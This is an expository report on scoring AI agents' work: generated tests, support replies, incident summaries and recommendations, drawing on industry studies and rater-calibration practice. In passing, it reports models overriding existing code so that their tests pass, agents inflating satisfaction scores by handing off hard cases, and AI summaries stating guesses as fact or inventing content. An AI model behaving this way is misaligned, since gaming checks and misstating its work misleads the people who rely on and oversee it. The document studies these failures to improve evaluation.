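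Partial credit is more useful to developers improving an agent, because it can show progress long before any output is acceptable and show which requirements the agent misses. Acceptance is the measure that matters to a shop that plans to send replies unchecked. A shop whose employees check every reply needs a third figure, the time needed to find and fix the faults.

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how long a task would take if a professional checked the model's output, used it if it beat the professional's own standard and otherwise redid the whole task. A professional working alone needed 404 minutes on average. With GPT-5, which won 39% of the time, the estimate works out at about 360 minutes. With GPT-4o, it is about 464 minutes, which is longer than working alone.

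The estimate may understate the savings because it counts a losing output as worthless, although nearly half of GPT-5's losing outputs were acceptable. It also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which could exceed the savings. The estimate depends heavily on how long checking takes compared with doing the work. A nearly correct engineering report might save days, but an employee can write a two-sentence reply about a lamp almost as quickly as they can check one.

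Developers can get the missing figure by asking raters whether they would use the output as it is, use it after changes, or start again. They can then time the raters who choose changes as they make them.

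## Field studies of generated test cases

A test case is a short program that runs a piece of code and checks the result with one or more *assertions*, lines that fail if the result is wrong. Programs can do more of the scoring for test cases than for customer replies because they can run the tests. Software companies have recorded what their engineers did with thousands of generated tests.

Suppose the shop uses this function to decide whether a customer's claim is still open:

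```python
def claim_open(days, damaged):
    if damaged:
        return days <= 60
    return days <= 30
```

Three agents each write a set of tests, or *test suite*. The first suite checks the days on either side of each limit. The second searches for the last day a claim is open, and the third compares every day from 0 to 100 with a list taken from the policy. The suites look quite different, but all three are acceptable.

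### Four automatic checks

**Does the test build?** A test that doesn't compile, or doesn't load in a language such as Python, is useless, but one that builds and passes can still mislead. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) found that models sometimes responded to errors by writing new classes to override the existing code, instead of correcting the test. A test that defines its own copy of `claim_open` could pass without running the shop's version.

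A generated test should pass every time it runs on correct code. A *flaky* test passes on some runs and fails on others although nothing has changed, perhaps because it depends on today's date. Meta's first tool ran each test five times and discarded any that failed any run. This catches most very unstable tests, but a test that fails on 10% of runs has a 59% chance of passing all five. It would take 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

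**Does it cover new code?** *Line coverage* is the share of lines of code that the tests run. A new test adds coverage if it runs a line that no existing test runs. Coverage doesn't depend on what the test asserts, so a test that calls `claim_open` twice and checks nothing can cover the whole function.

**Does it fail when someone plants a fault?** Developers make small changes to the code, each producing a faulty version called a *mutant*. A test *kills* a mutant if it passes on the original code and fails on the mutant. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the tests kill. Four mutants of `claim_open` might change `<= 60` to `< 60`, change 60 to 30, change `<= 30` to `< 30`, and swap the rules for damaged and undamaged goods:

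| Suite | Lines covered | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|
| Days on either side of each limit | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Last open day | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Every day from 0 to 100 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Day 32 only, damaged and undamaged | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| Two calls, no assertion | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 |

All five suites have the same coverage, but the mutation score separates the last two from the rest. However, some mutants, called *equivalent mutants*, behave exactly like the original program. For example, changing `days <= 60` to `days < 61` makes no difference when `days` is a whole number, so no test can kill that mutant, and it should not count towards the score. No program can identify every equivalent mutant.

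Real bugs are a more direct test than planted ones, but they are harder to use fairly. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), generated tests detected 69% of 29 historical Python bugs, compared with 17% for existing human-written tests. However, the study generated its tests for a bug-fixing scenario, while the human tests were general-purpose. Bugs in such collections have also often already got past the existing tests.

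### What people have to judge

Nobody knows for certain that the code is correct, so the checks judge tests against the current code. Suppose a programmer typed 30 instead of 60 in the damage rule. A model that read the code might write a test asserting that a damage claim is closed on day 32. The test would build, pass every time, add coverage and kill mutants, but it would fail once somebody corrected the function. A rater needs the damage policy to see that the test is wrong.

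A test can also be correct but too weak. *Industrial Practice of LLM-Based Test Case Carving and Assertion Generation (Experience Paper)* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a generated test of a search for the game "Dota2". The test checked only that the search returned something. The engineer's version also checked that "Dota2" appeared in the result's title.

The opposite fault is to check too much. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists patterns that usually signal a false alarm, such as tests that require a certain number of internal function calls or a fixed order of stored values. Such tests break when a programmer tidies the code without changing what it does. You et al. recommend checking a few stable results rather than everything, since timestamps and counters change in normal use.

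A short rubric can cover these points. The examples in it are for `claim_open`, and a team should replace them with anchors from its own agents' tests:

| Criterion | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour (required) | The policy supports the expected result: "a damage claim is open on day 60" | Correct but too weak: "the function returns true or false" | The policy contradicts the result or gives no basis for it: "a damage claim is closed on day 32" |
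| Survives a rewrite | Checks only the answer | Checks the answer and an internal detail | Checks only an internal detail, such as the number of function calls |
| Readable | Name and body explain the case: `test_damage_claim_closes_after_day_60` | Only the name or the body explains it | Neither does: `test_claim_2`, with unexplained numbers |
| Adds something | Checks day 61 when the suite has only day 60 | Checks day 45 when the suite already has day 44 | Repeats an existing test under a new name |

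A test that gets 0 for intended behaviour fails outright. For the others, raters can say separately whether they would keep the test.

Raters may not need to read code to judge the first criterion. Becker and colleagues found that engineers answered much faster when asked whether a change in behaviour was intended than when they had to study a test. A claims handler could similarly judge the sentence "a damage claim is closed on day 32".

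### Meta's two test generators

*Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024) describes TestGen-LLM, which extended test classes (files of related tests) that engineers had already written. It applied the first three checks in order (whether a test builds, passes reliably and adds coverage) and discarded any test that failed one. In a trial on 86 test classes from Instagram, 75% of the classes got at least one new test that built, 57% got one that also passed reliably, and 25% got one that also added coverage. The abstract presents these figures as shares of test cases, but they are shares of test classes, and the success rate per attempt was only about 4%.

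Engineers then reviewed the surviving tests during three events devoted to testing:

| Event | Submitted | Accepted | Rejected or abandoned | Not reviewed | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, November 2023 | 17 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Instagram, December 2023 | 42 | 36 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Facebook, December 2023 | 280 | 144 | 64 | 61 | 11 |

Alshahwan and colleagues report an acceptance rate of 73%. The rate calculated from the table is 74% excluding tests that were withdrawn or never reviewed, and 58% counting every submitted test.

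The setting probably affected acceptance rates too. At the second Instagram event, two of the researchers looked at the tests first, and the engineers knew that generated tests were coming. The engineers accepted 90% of the tests they decided on. The Facebook engineers had no such preparation and accepted 69%, although their code was also different.

The tests rejected at Instagram had problems that the filters missed. Two had no assertion, two checked several things at once, and one tested a trivial function. The models often produced almost identical tests under different names, so Meta added a filter for copies.

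Total coverage was also misleading. At the first event, TestGen-LLM's 17 tests covered 1,460 new lines, more than any engineer's tests, but a single test accounted for 1,326 of those lines, and the median per test was 2.5.

Meta's next tool, ACH, wrote tests to catch specific faults rather than to increase coverage. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model first planted a privacy fault in a piece of code, creating a "mutant". A second step tried to remove mutants that behaved the same as the original code, and a model then wrote a test that passed on the original and failed on the mutant. From 10,795 classes of code, ACH produced 571 tests, each of which caught a planted fault that the existing tests missed. Almost half (277) added no line coverage, so TestGen-LLM would have discarded them.

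Engineers from two messaging products reviewed 191 of these tests and again accepted 73%. But they judged only 36% to be possibly or definitely related to privacy, the purpose of the exercise. They accepted many of the others for covering important code or handling an unusual case. The acceptance rate therefore measured general usefulness and was a poor measure of relevance to privacy.

Acceptance also depended on the team. Messenger's engineers accepted 90 of 100 tests, while WhatsApp's accepted 50 of 91, even though WhatsApp's engineers rated their tests as slightly more relevant. Foster and colleagues suggest that the teams have different cultures, but with only six reviewers in each team, a few strict individuals could also explain much of the gap.

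Engineers' decisions to accept tests weren't independent of the automatic checks. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) reports that engineers were more likely to accept an irrelevant test if it added coverage, which was noted in the summaries they read. A team that wants human judgement as separate evidence should hide the coverage figure from raters until they have scored the test.

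### Studies from 2026

You et al. report the highest acceptance rate among these deployments. Their tool, NL2Test, writes tests from a description of what a user does and a recording of the resulting network traffic. Between March and December 2025, engineers at a large internet company adopted 2,730 of its 3,196 tests, or 85.4%. But in the four weakest business lines, adoption ranged from 0% to 55.6%. Two of these lines had content that changed too quickly for precise assertions, and the other two used technical formats that the tool handled badly. A team whose software resembles theirs would learn more from those figures than from the average.

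Engineers' willingness to merge a test is the most rigorous measure of its quality, according to You and colleagues. They also infer from the high adoption rate that most tests needed little or no change, but the rate alone doesn't show how much editing was needed. Several teams said adopted tests had later exposed real faults, which is better evidence of the tests' quality.

Becker and colleagues counted confirmed bugs directly. Their tests are meant to reveal a bug by failing on a proposed code change before it goes live. After automated judges and people picked out promising failures, the researchers asked 41 engineers whether the new behaviour was intended. Eight cases were real bugs, four of them serious. This 20% rate would be poor for tests that a company keeps, but here an engineer spent only a few minutes on a false alarm.

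Blind ratings avoid some of the pressures of a real deployment. In *Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration for Unit Test Generation via Human-Testing-Inspired Workflows* (2026), ten Java developers rated 400 tests without knowing which of four tools had written them. The scale ran from 1 to 3:

| Tool | Assertions | Ease of adoption | Layout | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TestAgent | 2.95 | 2.71 | 2.72 | 2.70 |
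| ChatUniTest | 2.76 | 2.65 | 2.80 | 2.55 |
| HITS | 2.49 | 2.33 | 2.45 | 2.38 |
| EvoSuite | 2.07 | 2.05 | 2.27 | 1.78 |

The paper concludes that its own tool, TestAgent, consistently scored highest, but ChatUniTest scored higher on layout. TestAgent's score of 2.95 for assertions is so close to the maximum that a better tool could hardly have scored higher. The study used only code for which all four tools had produced a working test, so it probably left out the hardest cases.

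### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to merge

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has studied what tests miss when they are used to score an agent's code. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of its solutions and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed all the maintainers' tests, but none of these included adequate tests of its own, and three had poor documentation. The staff estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each.

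That study was small, and its reviewers didn't maintain the projects. In a larger one, METR (2026) had four maintainers of three projects review 296 changes by five models from 2024 and 2025, without telling them who had written each change. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before and accepted only 68% of them, which shows how much a single decision to merge can depend on the reviewer.

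METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, the acceptance rate for human work. After this adjustment, acceptance was still 24 percentage points below the share of changes that passed the automatic tests. Because the human rate came from only 47 changes, its true value could plausibly lie between 55% and 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points.

Some rejected changes had poor style, while others broke other code or failed to solve the problem. The maintainers had instructions to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. But the models had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards, and newer models may do better.

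Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. METR found little sign of this in its sample. Maintainers reviewed solutions that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a solution to only one of them. But people had already screened the benchmark METR used for unfair tests, which most projects haven't done.

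### Acceptance as a measure

Engineers have to keep using the tests they accept, so their decisions reflect real use more directly than ratings from paid outsiders. They also consider faults that no rubric lists, as clients do when deciding whether to accept freelance work. But quality isn't their only reason for accepting or rejecting a test.

Some reviewers approve code too hastily. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) examined 77,949 merged *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a project's code. It found that 62% of approvals came without a comment and that 509 came faster than anyone could have read the change. Reviewsaur sells a code-review product, so it may benefit from these findings. Reviewers who left no comment may still have read the change carefully. The 509 fast approvals are stronger evidence of haste, but they are a small share of the total.

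Courtesy also affects how people review contributions. Lamb (2026) writes in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that maintainers of the database project Apache DataFusion used to feel they owed a review to anyone who had worked hard on a contribution. Meeting that obligation became impossible when open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October, many of them apparently generated from short prompts. A generated test may therefore get a kinder review when a colleague submits it than when a bot does.

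Some reviewers reject work because of its source. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that maintainers usually gave no reason for closing or flagging these pull requests, and that some of the reasons they did give amounted to "looks AI to me". But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Roy, 2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, found that respondents did not consider AI authorship alone grounds for rejection. They cared more about whether the change had a clear purpose and a person who would answer for it. These are self-reports, and respondents may act differently when they have many changes to review.

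Selection can raise the acceptance rate before any reviewer sees a test. TestGen-LLM discarded most of its attempts, and NL2Test's users chose when to use it. A team should therefore report how many tests the agent generated and how many of those passed the filters, were reviewed by people, and were accepted with and without changes.

The team should also keep tracking work after it is accepted. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, traced 6,774 merged pull requests by coding agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work. If 10% of the human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' would. The agents may have had different kinds of tasks, so this doesn't prove that their code was worse, but the later fixes show that merged work can still contain faults.

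A team can check how much an acceptance rate depends on the reviewers by adding tests of known quality to the queue, with the reviewers' prior consent. Some should be good, and others should have a serious fault, such as a missing assertion or the wrong time limit. If reviewers accept many of the faulty tests, a high acceptance rate is weak evidence that the agent's tests are good. If they reject many of the good ones, the agent may be better than its acceptance rate suggests.

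## Field studies of support replies, incident summaries and recommendations

A program cannot score a support reply, an incident summary or a recommendation by running test cases, so a rater has to compare it with something outside the text, such as the customer's account, the record of the incident, or the facts available when the agent gave its advice. Raters who see only the text can judge its tone and clarity but not whether it is true.

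### Support replies

An acceptable support reply solves the customer's problem within company policy, makes no false statements, including about what the agent has done, and promises only what the agent can do. A rater therefore needs the whole conversation, the policy in force at the time, and the account record from before and after the reply.

When this material has gaps, raters guess. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, describes a customer who could not pay and sent a screenshot of the error. The log contained neither the screenshot nor the agent's last reply. A language model gave the agent 0 for proactivity, while a human rater gave it 1, inferring that it had made an effort. The paper favors the score from the human, who knew the work better, but neither rater could see what the agent did. It would be safer to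 mark such a conversation as impossible to score.

Call centres have long scored their human staff with a *scorecard*, a rubric of mostly yes-or-no questions such as whether the employee greeted the customer. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) say in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* that reviewers typically check less than 5% of conversations, and that the scores can affect pay and promotion.

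Reviewing only 5% of conversations makes individual scores unreliable, even if every reviewer is perfect. For an employee who has 400 conversations a month, that is 20 conversations. Someone who handles 80% of conversations acceptably would score anywhere from 65% to 95% in most months. An AI agent's score would vary just as much if reviewers checked only 20 of its conversations.

Reviewers should also not see an agent's earlier scores. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tested 18 language models as reviewers and changed details that should not matter, such as the employee's name or politeness. On average, between 5.4% and 13.0% of yes-or-no verdicts flipped, depending on the model. Information about past performance had the worst effect, flipping up to 16.4% of verdicts. The experiment did not test human reviewers, but hiding old scores from them has no downside.

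### Calibration sessions in call centres

Call centres try to keep reviewers consistent through calibration sessions. *Call Calibration*, a US government guide, recommends sessions of at least an hour, covering five or six recordings that reviewers receive in advance. It advises new teams to aim first for overall scores within five points, or 10%, of each other, then gradually tighten the target.

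A target for overall scores can hide serious disagreement between reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each give a conversation 45 out of 50, but one deducted five points for a missing greeting and the other for false information about a fee. A team should therefore compare scores on each criterion.

The University of Wisconsin Survey Center (2017) uses a similar method to train people who monitor telephone interviews. The trainees score a recording independently, then discuss each category with a supervisor. One drawback the centre lists is that group dynamics can discourage people from taking part. Collecting everyone's scores before the discussion at least records what each person thought.

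There is little published evidence on how consistently call-centre reviewers score or whether these sessions help. Trials of rater training in medicine and management are a better guide than how common the sessions are in call centres.

Studies of AI agents sometimes collect several ratings but make little use of them. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), three people scored retail and telecom conversations, and a more senior fourth person settled large disagreements, but the main comparison with automated judges used only the first set of human scores. Averaging all three sets would probably have given a more reliable standard.

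### Customer satisfaction and correct policy

A customer will probably be happy to get a refund that the policy forbids, and may not be happy when correctly told that her credit limit cannot be raised. Customers also usually answer surveys right after a conversation, before they can discover that a promised card never arrived.

In *Testing the Testers* (2025), ten people evaluated each of 60 simulated conversations with a voice agent. The evaluators most often gave a satisfaction score of 4 out of 5, and many gave a 5, but they judged that the agent had achieved the expected outcome in only 76.7% of the evaluations.

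The digital bank Nubank has compared pass-or-fail checks with real customers' satisfaction. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps customers whose bank card has not arrived. Three operations analysts who knew the bank's rules labelled conversations on checks such as whether the agent had looked up the delivery data and fully resolved the problem. They also wrote down their reasons. The team tuned automated judges to match the majority labels, then used the judges to score successive versions of the agent.

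Nubank measured satisfaction with a variant of the *Net Promoter Score*, the percentage of customers who would enthusiastically recommend a service minus the percentage who are unhappy with it. Customers were happier with versions of the agent that failed fewer checks. The best versions reduced the average failure rate by 20 to 25 percentage points and raised the score by 37 points, while a version that barely reduced failures had little effect on satisfaction.

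This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the checks can predict satisfaction in general. Later versions could do more, such as order a replacement card without human help, which would improve both measures. The team had also used the checks to discard unpromising versions, so customers never rated those. Results from Nubank's other agents are less consistent. The debt agent's failure rate fell by 3.5 points, while satisfaction rose by 40. The credit-limit agent's failures on account details and empathy fell by 15 and 11 points, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5.

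An agent can also raise its satisfaction score by avoiding customers with hard problems, as Gupta and colleagues point out. Suppose 60 customers with easy problems give an agent a Net Promoter Score of +60, and 40 with hard problems give it −20. Its overall score is +28. If it passes the hard cases to human staff, its score rises to +60, even though its replies are no better. A company should also report the *self-service rate*, the share of customers whose problem the agent resolves without human help.

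Transfers also make comparisons with human staff misleading. Satisfaction with Nubank's card agent was 10 points below satisfaction with expert staff. If the staff received the cases the agent could not handle, the gap on equally difficult cases could be larger.

### Checking the account instead of the wording

A reply that promises a new bank card is worthless if nobody has ordered one. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, score agents on what they do, what they avoid doing and the state they leave behind. For example, an agent that clears space on a phone must check that a backup exists before it deletes any files. The same kinds of check would suit a missing bank card:

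| Check | Missing bank card |
|---|---|
| Required action | The agent confirms the delivery address before it orders a new card |
| Forbidden action | The agent changes the address without verifying the customer's identity |
| Final state | The old card no longer works, and exactly one new card is on order |

These checks accept any wording and any sensible order of steps. They also catch an agent that satisfies the customer by breaking a security rule.

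The best of 16 models met every requirement in 48.3% of Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's 205 scenarios. That figure is weak evidence of everyday performance, because they kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed. They also used a language model to simulate the phone, whereas a company can read its own account records directly.

Raters still have to check the reply for false statements and judge its clarity and tone, but they don't have to work out from its wording whether the agent ordered the card.

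### A rubric for incident summaries

Engineers write an incident summary so that people who weren't involved can understand a failure and decide what to do next. An acceptable summary covers the impact, the main events, the cause, the actions taken and what remains unresolved. It must also not state anything with more certainty than the evidence allows. Raters need the full incident record, including times and comments, and should know who the summary is for.

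Suppose an online shop's checkout fails from 14:05 to 14:40 and the shop loses 1,240 orders. An alert reaches the engineers at 14:12. They suspect a software release from 13:58 and reverse it at 14:31. The shop's card payment processor also had a fault, which ended at 14:38, and nobody has established which problem caused the outage. The platform team is investigating the cause, while the payments team is checking whether the shop charged customers for failed orders. Both teams will report on Friday.

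Two agents summarise the incident:

- Customer-focused: "Between 14:05 and 14:40, 1,240 orders failed at checkout. The payments team is checking whether we charged any of those customers. The cause is unconfirmed. We suspect the 13:58 release, which engineers have reversed, but our card processor also had a fault at the time. The platform team is investigating, and both teams report on Friday."
- Engineering-focused: "A faulty release at 13:58 broke checkout from 14:05. An alert reached engineers at 14:12. They reversed the release at 14:31, and checkout recovered at 14:40. In total, 1,240 orders failed. The payments team is checking whether we charged any of those customers and reports on Friday."

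| Criterion | Levels | Customer-focused | Engineering-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 2: what failed, how much and for how long; 1: part of this; 0: none of it | 2 | 2 |
| Timeline | 2: start, detection and end; 1: start and end only; 0: missing or wrong | 1 | 2 |
| Cause (required) | 2: gives the cause with the certainty the record supports, and the evidence; 1: right certainty but no evidence; 0: missing, or presents a suspicion as fact or a confirmed cause as a guess | 2 | 0 |
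| Actions taken | 2: what people did, when, and what followed; 1: only what they did; 0: missing, or an action nobody took | 1 | 2 |
| Open items | 2: every unresolved question, who will answer it and when; 1: some of this; 0: none of it | 2 | 1 |
| Total out of 10 | | 8 | 7 |
| Cause above 0, plus 5 of the other 8 points | | pass | fail |

The engineering-focused summary has the better timeline and is easier to follow. On the four criteria other than cause, it scores 7 to the other summary's 6. But it presents the release as the confirmed cause and leaves out the card processor's fault, so its readers might stop investigating a problem that could happen again. Even if the platform team later proves that the release was the cause, nobody knew that when the agent wrote the summary.

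The customer-focused summary passes even though it omits the alert. A team could also make the timeline a required criterion if its readers need to know how quickly the engineers noticed the problem.

### Google's incident summaries

Google (2024) showed its security teams 50 summaries written by people and 50 written by a language model, without revealing which were which. The teams rated the model's summaries 10% higher. In a separate sample of 300, using the model cut the time needed to write a summary by 51%.

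Google also found some of the errors that the rubric is designed to catch. An earlier version of the instructions led the model to draw conclusions from hypotheses. When an incident record was very short, the model invented most of the summary, so Google stopped using the model for records under 200 tokens (roughly 150 words).

A later Google study, *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025), had a less favourable result. Fifteen security analysts compared human and AI summaries of 50 past incidents. For each incident, they read the original record, then chose the better summary and explained their choice. They preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%).

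The analysts' explanations show why a single preference isn't enough. They found factual errors in the AI summary in 42% of comparisons, but in the human summary in only 4%. One analyst said an AI summary "states a guess at the vector for the key leak", meaning how the key had leaked. The analysts found details missing from the AI summary in 35% of comparisons, but praised its completeness in 41%, often because it contained details missing from the human one.

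Whether raters had read the incident record may explain part of the difference between the two studies, because a rater who hasn't read it cannot easily notice that a polished summary leaves something out. It is unclear from Google's 2024 account whether its raters had read the records. The studies also used different incidents and instructions, so the comparison doesn't prove that access to the records changed the result. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model in the later study, is long out of date, and newer models may make fewer errors.

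Kramer and colleagues also tested summaries that analysts wrote by editing AI drafts. Two other analysts preferred these to the original human summaries in 77% of 150 comparisons, rated the two equal in 11% and preferred the originals in 11%.

However, the analysts who edited the drafts knew they were in an experiment, whereas the people who wrote the original summaries may have been in a hurry to close an incident. The edited summaries were also longer, with a median of 345 characters compared with 264. The analysts wrote other summaries from scratch during the same experiment, and comparing the edited drafts with those would have tested AI assistance more fairly. Editing took an average of 250 seconds and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference was not statistically significant.

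### Recommendations: reasoning and outcome

Raters should judge a recommendation on what the agent knew or could have found out at the time. They should not see how it turned out, because the outcome is an unreliable sign of how good the recommendation was.

*DAYJOB* (2026), from the data company Surge AI, includes a tax case in which Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024, asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. US homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of gain from tax if they have lived in the property for at least two of the five years before the sale. An agent correctly told her that either date would satisfy this rule but didn't warn her that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027.

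If Anna sells in January 2027, the omission of the deadline will cost her nothing. The advice was still incomplete, because a sale can fall through and she might have waited for a better price. OpenAI's Astra failed to identify the deadline in all five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus identified it every time.

A rubric for Anna's question could contain these criteria:

| Criterion | What an acceptable recommendation does | Anna's sale |
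|---|---|---|
| Constraints (required) | Recommends only options that meet the user's limits and the law | Both dates satisfy the residence rule |
| Evidence | Relies on facts that a source or record supports | The date she moved out matches her records |
| Comparison | Explains what the user gains and gives up with each option | Compares the tax due for a sale in each year |
| Warnings (required) | Mentions anything likely to change the user's decision | She stops qualifying around the end of August 2027 |
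| Certainty | Separates known facts from assumptions | Points out if no record confirms how long she lived there |

Raters need the user's request, any records the agent could read, and the relevant rules. Every recommendation leaves something out, so before scoring starts, specialists should list which omissions would be serious. One test of seriousness is whether a reasonable client would have acted differently if the agent had mentioned the missing fact.

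The warning has to be a required criterion. Surge AI passes any attempt that meets at least 95% of the criteria, so an answer to a task with 20 or more criteria could pass without mentioning the deadline.

A single outcome, good or bad, is weak evidence about the reasoning behind a recommendation, but outcomes across many recommendations are still useful. If options that raters approved keep failing, the rubric is probably missing a constraint.

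### Recommendations with many acceptable options

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored agents on 77 everyday tasks, such as choosing a product or planning a trip. The rubric writers did not choose a correct option in advance. In a task about renting a studio flat, the agent can recommend any one to three properties whose monthly cost and initial payment stay within the user's limits. Programs check the arithmetic, an automated judge checks that the cited listings support the rents and dates, and another judge scores the quality of the advice on a five-point scale.

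Two people who checked whether web pages supported the agents' claims agreed well, with a weighted kappa of 0.81. Two people who scored the quality of parts of the agents' work agreed less, with a kappa of 0.64. A team that can't afford several raters for everything should therefore use them to score quality rather than to check claims against sources.

The agents often missed needs the user hadn't stated. One user wanted to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, to rent out for short stays, and asked for a quick check of the market. GPT-6 Sol mentioned that the property would have to be legally eligible but didn't check whether local rules allowed short-term rentals. If the rules prohibit them, the rest of the advice is of little use.

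In other cases, the agent found the important fact but did not pass it on. A user who wanted to estimate the pay of machine-learning engineers asked for official wage figures for software developers. GPT-6.1 Sol found that the figures also covered software testers, but left this out of its final table and summary. Among four high-scoring systems, this kind of omission was slightly more common than failing to look into the need at all. Raters who read only the recommendation cannot tell the two failures apart, but the agent's developers need to, because the first calls for better writing and the second for better research.

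The date of scoring also matters. Huang and colleagues checked claims against live web pages because they wanted the score to reflect whether the advice was still valid. Prices and availability could change after an agent had finished, and when the researchers rescored one set of outputs 30 days later, the average fell from 69.0% to 61.4%. A team that wants to compare the reasoning of two agents should instead save the pages and score both agents against the same copies.

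### Suggested causes and fixes for cloud incidents

In *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models*, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 Microsoft engineers about recent incidents that the engineers had resolved themselves. Each engineer scored suggested causes and fixes from 1 to 5 for correctness and readability.

The best model's average correctness was 2.88 for causes and 3.16 for fixes. The models are obsolete, and even these modest scores overstate their performance, because four of the six models offered five suggestions each and the engineer scored only the best one. If each suggestion had an independent 20% chance of being useful, at least one of five would be useful 67% of the time. The engineers already knew the real cause, but someone dealing with a live incident would have to work out which suggestion to trust. One engineer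 worried that a wrong suggestion could make an investigation take longer.

The engineers' scores also showed a weakness of measuring overlap with the real fix. CodeBERT, one of the older models, produced only two different fixes for 1,780 incidents. It still had a higher BLEU score than Davinci, a version of GPT-3, because its generic sentences resembled many of the real fixes. The engineers rated CodeBERT's fixes 1.52 for correctness on average, and Davinci's 3.04.

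Later research has made the data public but has not solved the scoring problem. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 incident reports from Microsoft, Google, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed sentences that gave away the cause or the fix, so that models had to work from what was known at the start. Raters need the same kind of edited record to judge reasoning without being influenced by the outcome.

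Tran and colleagues scored eight models by how closely the models' suggestions resembled the published causes and fixes. They acknowledge that such measures can give a wrong cause a high score, as word overlap did for the polite refusal in the lamp example. On their measure of similarity in meaning, all eight models averaged between 77 and 82 out of 100 for causes. It is hard to tell from such a narrow range which models would help an engineer.

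Even the published causes are an imperfect standard. Two researchers independently marked the summary, cause and fix in each report. Their agreement (kappa) was about 0.9 for reports from Microsoft and Google, but 0.63 to 0.64 for those from GitHub and Atlassian. If people disagree about which words in a report describe the cause, a model can lose points for choosing different ones.

### Who should rate each kind of output

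These studies relied on people with very different knowledge of the work:

| Rater | Can judge well | May miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incident owner | Whether the cause and events are right, including details nobody wrote down | Gaps that the owner's own memory fills, or how plausible a suggestion looked before anyone knew the cause |
| Outside expert with the record | Whether the record supports each statement and a newcomer could follow it | Events that nobody recorded |
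| Customer | Whether the problem is solved and how much effort it took | Breaches of policy, or faults that appear later |

Incident owners are the best judges of the cause, but they need to score soon after the incident. Some of Microsoft's engineers could not remember an incident clearly after two months. Ahmed and colleagues also point out that even experts struggle to evaluate suggestions for an incident they did not work on.

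Outside experts are better placed to judge whether a summary makes sense to its readers, and they may also rate assisted work differently from the people who produced it. In the Google study, five of 13 analysts thought editing AI drafts led to better summaries, five preferred the quality of those they wrote from scratch, and three saw no difference. The two independent analysts strongly preferred the edited drafts to the original summaries. The comparisons were not identical, but they suggest that authors' opinions of their own work are a poor substitute for independent scores.

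A practical way to score an incident summary is to have the incident's owner check the facts and the certainty of the cause, while an expert from another team scores the rest with the incident record open. If the owner corrects a statement that the record seems to support, the record is incomplete, and the agent shouldn't lose points for relying on it.

For support replies, staff who know the policy should score correctness, and a program should check the account. The customer can report, preferably a few days later, whether the problem has gone away. For recommendations, specialists should set the constraints and list the serious omissions, but the user should decide how to weigh acceptable options. A tax adviser can tell Anna when she will lose the exclusion, but not whether a higher sale price is worth the wait.

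## Keeping scores consistent in long-running programmes

A company that keeps an agent in service must keep scoring its outputs, and a 4 in December should mean the same as a 4 in January. Exam boards have long dealt with this problem. In 2025, students in England produced more than 17 million exam scripts, and marking them took about 73,000 examiner contracts, according to the exam regulator, Ofqual (2025). Programmes this large check their raters before, during and after scoring, and teams that score agents can borrow most of these checks.

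### Qualifying tests

Even large programmes often give raters a qualifying test that is too short. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) describes an English test for about 1.7 million American students. Raters had two attempts to match the experts' scores on at least 70% of ten answers. A rater who matches the experts only 60% of the time has a 62% chance of reaching that threshold at least once. The programme also failed any attempt with a score two levels off, which would have stopped some of these raters. Raters who made such an error on one attempt but passed the other were slightly less accurate afterwards. Experience and education made no difference, so a test is a better basis for choosing raters than a CV.

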